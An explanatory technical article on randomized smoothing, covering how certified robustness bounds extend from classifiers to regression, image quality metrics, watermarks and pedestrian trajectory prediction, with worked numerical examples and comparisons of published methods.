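# Randomized smoothing for regression, segmentation, detection, reinforcement learning and generative models

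## How smoothing certifies a yes-or-no property, and why other outputs are harder

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a small change to a machine learning model's input cannot change its output by more than a stated amount. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs into one. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a classifier, the guarantee is simply that the class stays the same within a certain distance of the input. Researchers have since extended the method to models that output a number, a set of boxes, a labelled image, a series of actions or a piece of text. The mathematics changes little, but researchers disagree about what the method should guarantee for these outputs.

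An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a model go wrong. On a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The usual measure of its size is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers often have an accuracy near zero under perturbations of length only 0.5. Many defences stopped the attacks known at the time but later failed against stronger ones. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated length, including those from attacks not yet invented.

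### The base model and the smoothed model

Take any classifier f and call it the base model. The smoothed model g returns, at an input x, the class that f is most likely to return on x plus noise:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The noise is Gaussian and independent in every input coordinate, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the certificate that later work builds on. Two earlier papers had guarantees for the same construction, but those guarantees always understated the smoothed model's robustness.

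Seferis, Wu and colleagues give the intuition for why noise helps in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). A tiny perturbation of the input can change the base model's answer arbitrarily, but the smoothed model's answer depends on a cloud of points around the input, and a small shift in the input leaves most of that cloud where it was. The certificate therefore applies only to the smoothed model, and the base model remains as fragile as before.

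### The event bound

Let E be an event that is either true or false of a single run of the base model: the class is "cat", say, or the predicted steering angle is below ten degrees. Suppose E has probability p when the noise is centred on x. Then for every perturbation of length at most ε, E still has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

around the perturbed input. Here Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal random number is at most a, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, from a probability to a position on the bell curve. The formula turns p into a position, moves it left by ε/σ, and turns the result back into a probability.

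With p = 0.9 and ε = σ, the position is 1.28 and the lower bound is Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61, so an event that held in nine runs out of ten still holds in at least six. The lower bound is 0.78 for half that perturbation and 0.24 for twice it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the largest probability that E can reach. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state both bounds for any event fixed in advance.

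The formula comes from finding the worst case, which is the region of input space that holds a share p of the noise around x and loses the most when the noise moves to x + δ. This region consists of the points whose likelihood falls by the largest factor after the move, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to δ. It is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along δ the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x for the half-space to hold a share p. After a move of length ε, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε ahead of the new centre, x + δ, which gives the formula. The result doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, and it depends on the base model only through p.

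For a classifier the certificate follows in one step. Let the top class have probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. The first can fall only as fast as the lower bound allows and the second can rise only as fast as the upper bound allows, so the top class stays on top for every perturbation shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A is 0.9 and a single rival holds the remaining 0.1, the certified radius is 1.28σ. If the strongest rival holds only 0.05, the radius is 1.46σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because a base model with a flat boundary is consistent with them and changes class just beyond the radius.

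Raising σ increases the certified radius but also obscures the image with more noise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 to classify 49% of test images correctly with a certificate covering perturbations of length up to 0.5. The same smoothed model had an accuracy of 67% without any attack. For length 3.0 they needed σ = 1.0, which reduced certified accuracy to 12% and accuracy without an attack to 44%. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255, or a single pixel from black to white.

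### The bound for a mean

Many models return a number, and the obvious way to combine noisy numbers is to average them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that the event bound holds for the mean of any function with values between 0 and 1, with the mean taking the place of p. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derives this from the yes-or-no case by replacing each output with a coin toss. An output of 0.7, for example, becomes the toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The chance of heads under noise equals the mean of the original function, so the event bound for heads is also a bound for the mean.

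For outputs between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, rescaling is enough. If the mean under noise is m, then after any perturbation of length at most ε it lies between

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) − ε/σ)

and the same expression with a plus sign. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, wrote the bound in this form, mainly to show how weak it is. Take a scale from 0 to 100, a mean of 50 and ε = σ. The mean may then move anywhere between 15.9 and 84.1.

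The interval is so wide because the bound uses only the mean and the two limits. A base model that returns 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 100 on the other also has a mean of 50, so the bound must cover that case even if every noisy output fell between 49 and 51. The width also depends on the mean. On the same scale, a mean of 95 could move between 74.1 and 99.6, a much narrower range. Wider limits loosen the bound. With a scale from 0 to 1,000, a mean of 50 could rise to about 260. Without known limits, the bound gives no guarantee. These defects led Chiang and colleagues to percentile smoothing, which returns a chosen percentile of the noisy outputs instead of their mean.

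Measuring the variance of the noisy outputs as well as their mean can give a tighter bound on how far the mean can shift. Zhang and Frank (2026) derive such a bound in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, and it does not require the outputs to have limits. At ε = σ, the mean can shift by at most 1.31 standard deviations. On the 0 to 100 scale, a standard deviation of 5 would restrict the shift to 6.6, whereas the plain bound allows 34.1.

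### Sampling, failure probability and abstention

This assumes that p is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the base model on random noisy copies of the input. Their procedure first draws a small batch, 100 copies in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as a guess. It then draws a fresh, much larger batch, usually 100,000 copies, and counts how often that class appears. The second batch has to be fresh because the class may have won the first count partly by luck. The procedure uses the new count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for proportions. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

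The failure probability is the chance that such a certificate is wrong because the sample was unlucky. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the lower bound on that class's true probability is then about 0.87, and the radius is about 1.1σ instead of the 1.28σ that a probability of 0.9 would give. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all copies agree, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives at most 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000, so each increase of 0.6σ to 1σ takes ten times as many copies.

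Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while predicting its class from 100 noisy copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds. Prediction can also abstain when the two leading classes are too close to separate. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed model's class, but may bring the two leading classes so close that the prediction procedure abstains most of the time, which can harm a system that must always act.

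A certificate that also uses the runner-up's probability depends on several estimates, any of which may fail. The standard remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows by counterexample that halving it is not enough, and finds mistakes in how earlier papers divided it among the estimates. Accounting for these possible failures becomes much more demanding when one input yields a label for every pixel.

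*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up models with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a failure probability below 0.1% is too high where security is critical, and that smoothing's thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image are prohibitive. The first objection seems less serious to methodologically minded defenders of smoothing, because the failure probability can be made much smaller with only a modest reduction in the certified radius. The number of runs is harder to dismiss, since *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still treats 2,000 per input as typical.

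### Why a denoiser may come first

A certificate is of little use if the base model fails on noisy inputs, as models trained without noise usually do. Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images, but this is impractical for a large model that someone else has already trained. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a second model in front to remove the noise and leaves the original model unchanged.

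The certificate still holds with a denoiser because the event bound assumes nothing about the base model. The denoiser and classifier together form a new base model, and the noise is still added before either runs. Carlini and colleagues used a single step of a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. Without retraining either part, they reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at length 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At length 3.0, they were about 7 points below the previous best. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, a denoiser also helped an object detector. It raised average precision, a score for how well the predicted boxes match the real objects, from 9.5% to 32.0%, and the certified score from 0.4% to 4.2%.

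Any fixed processing after the noise leaves the certificate valid, but discarding noisy copies can invalidate it. Khilji and colleagues consider a system that discards nine copies in ten and finds that 90% of the rest agree on a label. The probability that a copy is kept and given that label is only 0.09, and the share of copies kept can change as the input moves. In one of their examples, applying the ordinary formula to the agreement among kept copies gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again.

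### What to promise when the output is not a class

To use the event bound, we have to choose an event, and for a classifier the obvious choice is that the predicted class stays the same. Requiring the output to stay the same is nearly useless for richer outputs. A predicted price or angle, or the labelling of an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels, changes at least slightly on almost every noisy copy of the input, so the event has a probability close to zero and there is nothing to certify. The same problem arises with text. Seferis and colleagues point out that treating each distinct answer as a class gives as many classes as there are possible word sequences, which is about 10⁹⁴ for 20-word answers and a vocabulary of 50,000.

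Someone therefore has to choose a coarser property, and as Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, observe, the right goal for structured outputs is not immediately obvious. Researchers have proposed seven:

- Limit every number: each number in the output, such as the coordinate of a box, stays between two stated values.
- Limit the distance the whole output moves: under a chosen measure of difference, the new output stays within a stated distance of the old one.
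- Fix each component or abstain: each pixel, for example, either keeps its label or receives none, a rule of Fischer and colleagues that *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adopts.
- Count surviving components: at least a stated number of the predictions for one input survive any single perturbation.
- Fix each action: an agent that acts step by step takes the same action under attack as it would have taken without one.
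- Limit the loss of total reward: the agent may act differently, but the sum of the rewards it collects does not fall below a stated value.
- Fix a yes-or-no judgement of the output: a generated text may change its wording, but the verdict on it, such as "harmless", stays the same.

Some of these methods were proposed to address weaknesses in others. Kumar and Goldstein turned to the distance between whole outputs because uncertainty accumulates when pixels are certified separately, and large images often have some pixels left without a certified label. The drawback is that a labelled street scene can stay very close to the original by overall overlap and still lose the one small region that marks a pedestrian.

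## Limit each number: percentile and median smoothing

For a model that predicts a number, such as a distance or a person's age, a natural guarantee is that no perturbation within the input radius can push the prediction outside a stated interval. The interval for a mean is often too wide to be useful, so Chiang and colleagues used percentiles instead, usually the 50th (the median).

### Why the mean is a poor choice

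Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead. It returns 50 metres on 1,999 of 2,000 noisy copies and 100,000 metres on the last. The median is 50 metres, but the mean is about 100. An attacker can move the mean a long way by making such outliers slightly more common, even if almost every other output stays the same, and a certificate for the mean has to allow for this.

To raise the median from 50 to 60 metres, the attacker has to increase the share of outputs at 60 metres or more to about half. The event bound limits how much the attacker can change that share. The median's certificate therefore depends on how closely the noisy outputs cluster, and it holds even if the output's range is unknown.

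Percentiles have two smaller advantages over the mean. If a model counts the people in a photograph, its median-smoothed version also returns a whole number, whereas the mean might be 3.4. Percentiles can also be converted directly from one scale to another. For example, the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median, so taking the logarithm of both ends of an interval for a distance gives an interval for its logarithm.

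### The definition and the lemma

Let f be a base model that returns a number and let G be the Gaussian noise. For any share p between 0 and 1, Chiang and colleagues define two versions of the percentile-smoothed model:

lower version: sup { y : P(f(x + G) ≤ y) ≤ p }

upper version: inf { y : P(f(x + G) ≤ y) ≥ p }

Here sup and inf are the top and bottom edges of the set in braces. The two versions agree unless the outputs leave a gap at the percentile. For example, if half of the noisy outputs are 0 and half are 10, the upper version of the median is 0 and the lower version is 10. The names look reversed because each version is named after the end of the certified interval where it appears. Either can serve as the smoothed model.

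The lemma uses two shifted percentiles:

p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For every perturbation δ shorter than ε, the p-th percentile at x + δ lies between the lower version of the p₋-th percentile and the upper version of the p₊-th percentile, both at x. For the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so the shifted percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). These are the 31st and 69th percentiles for ε = σ/2, the 16th and 84th for ε = σ, and roughly the 2nd and 98th for ε = 2σ.

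The proof applies the event bound to the event that the output is at or below a threshold. For the upper end, let b be the upper version at p₊, so that the output is at most b with probability at least p₊ when the noise is centred on x. After a perturbation shorter than ε, this probability is still above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ε/σ) by the event bound. That expression equals p because p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). The p-th percentile of the outputs around the perturbed input is therefore at most b.

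For the lower end, let a be the lower version at p₋ and take any threshold y below a. Around x, the output is at most y with probability p₋ or less. The plus-sign form of the event bound keeps this probability below p after the perturbation, so the p-th percentile is greater than y. Since this holds for every y below a, the percentile is at least a.

Nobody can narrow the interval using the distribution of the noisy outputs at x alone. Another base model could have the same distribution of noisy outputs at x, but with outputs that rise steadily along one direction in input space. Perturbations in that direction would move its median arbitrarily close to the upper end of the interval.

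The proof needs only a function and Gaussian noise, so it also applies when the noise is added to something other than the input. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds noise to a model's weights, to limit how much small changes to a stolen model can weaken a hidden mark of ownership.

### The mean and the median on the same outputs

Suppose a model's outputs range from 0 to 100 and, under noise, follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 1. (A normal distribution is unbounded, but the chance of an output outside this range is negligible.) With ε = σ, the shifted percentiles lie one standard deviation either side of the centre, so the median stays between 49 and 51. The basic bound for the mean guarantees only that it stays between 15.9 and 84.1.

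This comparison makes the median look better than it should, because better bounds for the mean exist. Zhang and Frank's variance bound limits the shift to 1.31. They also derive a tighter bound from the gradient, which is how fast the smoothed output changes as the input moves. If the base model is linear, the gradient accounts for all of the variance and the limit falls to exactly 1.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the whole distribution of noisy outputs by applying the event bound at many thresholds and adding up the results. For the normal distribution above, this also limits the shift of the mean to 1, if the distribution is known exactly.

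In practice the bounds have to be computed from a sample, which gives the median an advantage. Kumar and colleagues' estimate allows for the same sampling error at every threshold. With 2,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.00001, that error is 5.5 percentage points. The bound on the mean must therefore allow for 5.5% of outputs being as high as 100, the top of the scale, even if no output in the sample exceeded 54. Under their formula, the mean could then rise to about 64, or to about 310 if the scale ran to 1,000. The median's upper bound from the same copies would be about 51.2 on either scale.

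More copies would reduce the error, but without limits on the output, no finite sample can certify a mean for every possible base model. An output that occurs once in a million copies will probably not appear among 2,000, yet it can be large enough to dominate both the mean and the variance. Zhang and Frank acknowledge a related weakness in their confidence intervals for the variance and gradient, which become exact only as the number of copies grows. The intervals therefore aren't guaranteed to be strictly valid for any particular number of copies, although Zhang and Frank find the approximation accurate from about 10,000. The percentile method's guarantee is exact for any number of copies and any base model, which seems to me the best reason to prefer it.

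The median does worse when the outputs fall into two separate groups. Suppose 55% of the noisy outputs are 100 and 45% are 0. The median is 100, but with ε = σ the certified interval runs from 0 to 100, and an attacker may be able to make the median jump to 0. The mean is 55 and stays between 19 and 87. You also can't tell from a single number that there are two groups, so *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) smooths each group separately when predicting where a vehicle will go.

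### Estimating the interval from samples

Chiang and colleagues run the base model on n noisy copies and sort the outputs from the smallest, K₁, to the largest, Kₙ. They then need a rank q high enough that K_q is almost certainly at or above the true percentile at p₊. K_q falls short only if q or more of the n outputs lie below that percentile. Each output does so independently, with probability at most p₊, so the binomial distribution gives the worst case. K_q is a valid upper end with probability at least

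Σ C(n, i) · p₊ⁱ · (1 − p₊)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The procedure takes the smallest q for which this sum reaches the required confidence, and finds the rank for the lower end in the same way. The ranks depend only on n, ε/σ and the confidence, so one calculation serves every input.

In their main experiments, Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36, 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence for each end. The ratio ε/σ is 1.44 and Φ(1.44) is 0.925, so the shifted percentiles are the 7.5th and the 92.5th. On average, 1,850 of the 2,000 outputs fall below the upper percentile, with a standard deviation of about 12. The required confidence adds a margin of roughly four standard deviations, which puts the upper end at the 1,899th sorted value and the lower end at the 102nd. The interval spans the middle 90% of the noisy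 outputs, compared with 85% if the percentiles were known exactly.

The sum in Chiang and colleagues' paper runs from 1 to q, which is off by one. It gives the 1,898th value, with a failure probability of 0.000011 instead of 0.00001, so the error hardly matters. Separately, the certificate applies to the exact median, but a working system returns a sample median, which varies slightly from run to run.

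If the input radius is large enough, the interval has no finite end. For ε = 4σ, the upper percentile is the 99.997th. All 2,000 outputs fall below it about 94% of the time, so the largest output can't serve as an upper bound. Unless the output has a known maximum, the upper end is infinite. A finite upper end at 99.999% confidence would require about 364,000 copies. With 2,000 copies, the largest input radius that gives a finite interval is about 2.5σ.

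Raising σ brings the shifted percentiles closer to the median, but it also spreads out the noisy outputs. For a linear base model the two effects cancel exactly, so the interval's width depends only on ε. For a neural network, researchers have to find a good σ by experiment.

### Certified scoring of image quality

An image quality metric is a model that estimates how good a picture would look to a person. Developers use these metrics to compare compression and restoration software, and some search engines use them to rank images. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, point out that developers can exploit a metric's weaknesses to inflate the scores of their own software. The metric outputs a single number, so median smoothing applies directly. However, smoothing adds noise to every image, and noise is one of the defects that a quality metric should detect.

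Researchers judge these metrics mainly by rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when the metric puts images in the same order as people do. Gushchin and colleagues tested seven metrics against 14 attacks. Median smoothing reached a correlation of 0.64 on attacked images, and adding a denoiser raised this to 0.75. The certified change in the score was about 1.3% of the metric's range in both cases. They also divided the scale into grades and certified the grade, as for a classifier. With a diffusion model as the denoiser, this method reached a correlation of 0.76 but abstained on 7% to 10% of images. These tests used only ten images per attack, too few to separate methods with such close results.

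*Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) uses a small seven-layer denoiser designed specifically for quality scoring. Its training penalises differences between the cleaned and original pixels, pairs of images that the metric ranks differently from people, and changes in the metric's score relative to the original image. The smoothed score is the median score of 2,000 copies of the image, each noised and then denoised. The table gives the results on KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 rated photographs, averaged over five metrics. The loss is the drop in rank correlation caused by smoothing, and the width is the certified interval's width as a share of the metric's range.

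| Method | Loss, σ = 0.12, ε = 0.06 | Width | Loss, σ = 0.18, ε = 0.36 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| With an ordinary denoiser | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| With the specialised denoiser | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 4.3% |

A narrow interval does not show that a metric is good, because a metric that gave every image the same score would have an interval of width zero. Heavy noise can make all images look equally bad, which bunches their scores together and shrinks the intervals. This may explain why, on the two other collections that Shumitskaya and colleagues used, plain median smoothing had narrower intervals than the specialised denoiser at the larger radius, although it lost about ten times as much correlation.

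The certificates are still tight enough to be useful. In a test on 100 images with ε = 0.36, an attack raised the scores of the undefended metrics by an average of 5.0% of their range. With the specialised denoiser, the certified limit on the rise averaged 2.1%, and the observed rise was 0.14%. But the attack targeted the undefended metrics, so one designed for the smoothed version could probably raise scores more, up to the certified limit. Shumitskaya and colleagues also state that 2,000 copies allow an input radius of up to 3.295σ. That figure leaves no margin for sampling error. At 99.9% confidence the limit is about 2.7σ, and both of their settings are well within it.

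*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds noise to an image's features instead of to the image itself. It splits the metric into a large network that turns the image into features, a list of 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and a small network that turns the features into a score. The large network runs once. The small network then runs 2,000 times on noisy copies of the features, and the method takes the median score. Without a certificate, scoring an image takes 33 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for the 2024 method. With a certificate, it takes 6.9 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds for the 2024 method.

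On KonIQ, the correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.91 for noise levels of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Over the same noise levels, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 for the 2024 method and from 0.66 to about zero for plain median smoothing. These figures don't compare the methods at equal protection, because a noise level of 0.5 on features isn't equivalent to 0.5 on pixels.

The certificate also has a gap. The percentile lemma limits how far the score can move when the features change by a given amount. To extend this limit to changes in the image, the method measures how strongly the large network amplifies small changes at the original image and assumes that the amplification is the same throughout the input radius. The network is not linear, so it may amplify changes more at a perturbed image. A strict proof would need a limit on the amplification at every point within the radius. The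 method did hold up against an attack on 100 images that raised the undefended metric's scores by up to 60%, but this experiment does not prove that the certificate holds.

In the same experiments, with noise on the image, the mean, the trimmed mean (which discards the most extreme outputs before averaging) and the median had the same correlation with human ratings at every noise level. Outliers seem to be rare in image quality scoring, so the median's resistance to them doesn't improve accuracy there, and its advantage is its certificate.

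### Errors and outputs with several numbers

A certified interval limits how far an attack can move the smoothed output, but that output may already be wrong. If the true distance is 80 metres and the median is 50, an interval from 49 to 51 is valid even though every value in it is at least 29 metres off. On a test set, where the true value is known, the ends of the interval give the largest possible error under attack. In deployment the true value is unknown, so the certificate gives no limit on the error.

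For a model that returns several numbers, the method certifies each one separately. The intervals all hold under the same perturbation, so together they form a box that contains the smoothed output. The failure probabilities add up, but correcting for this changes the ranks only slightly. In the example with 2,000 copies, if the model returns 100,000 numbers and the total failure probability must stay at 0.00001, the rank for the upper end rises from 1,899 to about 1,920.

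A more serious problem is that the box doesn't show how the numbers move together. If two outputs always add up to 100 and each has an interval from 45 to 55, the box allows totals from 90 to 110. The separate medians may not form a possible output either. For example, a model might return three shares that add up to 1 and, under noise, give the whole amount to each share equally often. Each share is then 0 on two out of three noisy copies, so all three medians are 0 and don't add up to 1.

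One way round this is to smooth a single number that matters. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* for hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. Their mark is a string of 30 bits, and the detector accepts an image if it reads at least 25 of them (83%) correctly. They compared certifying each bit separately with median smoothing of the share of correct bits, and median smoothing gave lower certified rates of both missed marks and false detections. They attribute this to correlations between bits, which separate certificates ignore. If an attacker could flip any of the 30 bits but never more than two at once, separate certificates would count all 30 as lost, although at least 28 would survive any single attack.

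## Should a regression certificate be centred on the truth or on the prediction?

Percentile smoothing limits how far a prediction can move, but the prediction may already be wrong. Some researchers therefore certify that the output stays in an acceptable region around the correct value, such as within 5 metres of the true position. Others certify only that the smoothed prediction stays near its original value, because a deployed system can check this without knowing the correct one.

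### Staying in an acceptable region

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose a region around a reference value y, and a probability P. The model passes if each of its outputs lands in the region with probability at least P, under every perturbation within the input radius. Let p_A be the probability that a single noisy run lands in the region when there is no attack. The event bound then gives the largest input radius:

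ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With p_A = 0.95 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.80σ. With P = 0.5, it equals the radius of a binary classifier with the classes "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

This formula covers a single noisy run. Averaging many runs gives a steadier prediction, but one huge output can pull the average out of the region. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes α-smoothing, which runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input, sorts the outputs, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 the result is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

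Suppose that the region is an interval and that one noisy run lands in it with probability q. If at most αn of the n outputs fall outside, trimming removes all of them, whichever side they are on. The remaining outputs lie in the interval, and so does their average. If more than αn fall outside, the proof assumes the worst and counts the average as outside too. The number of outputs outside follows a binomial distribution, so the trimmed mean lies in the region with probability at least

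Σ C(n, k) · (1 − q)ᵏ · qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = αn, rounded to a whole number.

With 50 copies and q = 0.9, the bound without trimming is only 0.005, because all 50 outputs would have to be acceptable. It rises to 0.94 for α = 0.15 and to 0.99 for α = 0.2. Trimming helps only if α is somewhat larger than the share of bad outputs, which is 0.1 here.

The input radius is given by the formula for a single run, with P replaced by the value of q at which the sum equals P. For 50 copies, α = 0.2 and P = 0.99, this value is about 0.9. If p_A is 0.98, the radius is about 0.8σ. A single run would have no certificate, because 0.98 is below the required 0.99.

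The proof pools the outputs above the region with those below it, which reduces the certified radius. Suppose that 5% of the noisy outputs lie above the region and 5% below. With α close to one half and very many copies, α-smoothing certifies a radius of about 1.28σ. The percentile lemma treats the two sides separately and guarantees that the median stays inside the region up to 1.64σ, because an attacker would have to raise one of the 5% shares to half to move the median out.

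Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. In one scene they accepted errors of up to 5 metres and set P to 0.8. They scored each image by its error, plus a penalty of 1.5 metres once the perturbation exceeded the image's certified radius. α-smoothing had a better median score than the base model at every perturbation size. Plain averaging had reached similar results only with a widened region. However, they estimated p_A from 100 copies at 75% confidence, so the failure probability is 0.25, far above Cohen and colleagues' 0.001.

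The α-smoothing work is inconsistent about what y is. In the formal definition, y is part of a labelled example, which suggests that it is the correct value, but the text also describes the region as set by the user around f(x), the base model's output without noise. The proof works for both because the event bound needs only a region fixed in advance.

Zhang and Frank object to centring the region on either the correct value or f(x). Nobody knows the correct value when the system is running, and f(x) is the base model's prediction, while the system acts on the smoothed one. They add that centring the region on the smoothed prediction would invalidate the guarantee, because the centre would itself be random. A simple remedy is to set the centre with one batch of noisy copies and take the count from a fresh batch, as Cohen and colleagues do for classifiers.

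### Keeping the prediction near itself

Zhang and Frank use the mean of the noisy outputs, g(x), as the prediction. They certify that |g(x + δ) − g(x)| is at most a tolerance t for every perturbation δ within the input radius. Their simplest certificate needs only the variance C of the noisy outputs:

ε = σ√(ln(1 + t²/C)).

The mean at the perturbed input is a reweighted mean of the outputs at the original input. Each output's weight is the factor by which the perturbation changes the probability density of the noisy input that produced it. The weights have mean 1 and variance e^(ε²/σ²) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting shifts the mean by at most the standard deviation of the outputs times the standard deviation of the weights. Setting this product equal to t and solving for ε gives the formula.

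Adding the length G of the gradient gives a tighter limit on the shift:

Gε + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

The first term is the shift of a straight-line trend with slope G. This trend accounts for σ²G² of the variance. The second term bounds how much the rest of the variance can add to the shift, and for small perturbations it grows only with the square of ε.

Suppose the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the trend explains little of it (σG = 1 degree). For a perturbation of σ/4, the variance alone limits the shift to 1.27 degrees, and using the gradient as well lowers this limit to 0.47 degrees. For a perturbation of σ, the gradient lowers the limit proportionally less, from 6.55 to 5.15 degrees. The gradient therefore helps most when the perturbation is small compared with the noise.

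If the output has known limits, the worst case also depends on the mean, which determines how far the output can move. This worst case has no simple formula, but Zhang and Frank prove that the worst base model varies only along the gradient, so a computer can find it by solving a one-dimensional problem.

They compared these certificates with α-smoothing on a model that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The tolerance was 10 degrees and the test set had 100 digits. The last three columns show the share of digits whose prediction was within 10 degrees of the truth and whose certified radius was at least the stated length. Each method uses its best noise level.

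| Method | Noise level | Mean radius | Radius ≥ 0.10 | Radius ≥ 0.15 | Radius ≥ 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 65% | 39% | 7% |
| Mean, variance and limits | 0.06 | 0.090 | 57% | 2% | 1% |
| Mean, variance, limits and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 54% |

Without the gradient, Zhang and Frank's method does worse than α-smoothing, but the gradient lets them use far more noise. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified none of the digits because too few noisy outputs fell within 10 degrees. When estimating a person's age from a photograph with a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which failed to certify 59 of 100 faces.

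The comparison sets "success probability" to 0.9 for both methods, but for α-smoothing this is the chance that the prediction lands in the region, while for Zhang and Frank it is the confidence in their estimates of the variance and gradient. A failure probability of 0.1 is high for a certificate. In a separate test at a noise level of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals, an attack broke the tolerance inside the certified radius for 2 of 100 digits, in one case using only 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute both failures to sampling error, which is plausible, but a security-critical system would need many more copies or wider confidence intervals.

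### A test case: where will the pedestrian go?

An autonomous car must predict where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The input is a list of their past positions, which an attacker can alter by moving slightly oddly or by disturbing the car's sensors. The true positions become known a few seconds later, too late for the car to use them.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, centred their certificates on the prediction. They smoothed three pedestrian models that use nine past positions to predict the next twelve. The input radius was 0.1 metres over the whole past path, or about 3 centimetres per position if the attacker spreads the change evenly. They tried the mean and the median of the predictions for 100 noisy copies of the input. The certificate for the mean requires bounded outputs, and positions are unbounded,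 so they clipped every predicted coordinate to the range the model had produced on its training data. The median gave considerably smaller certified regions than the mean.

A denoiser also helped. For the EqMotion model, whose average error at the final position was 1.2 metres, it reduced the distance from the prediction to the farthest certified point from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. However, the published algorithm does not account for sampling error, so these regions are estimates, not strict guarantees.

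Researchers know the true path on a test set, so they can measure the largest error that a certified region allows. For EqMotion, smoothing raised the average final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but the largest error allowed by the certified region averaged 2.07 metres. The predicted path collided with a neighbour's true path in 10.6% of cases, while a neighbour came within the certified region in 57%. A planner that avoided every certified region would often have to stop for people who were in no danger.

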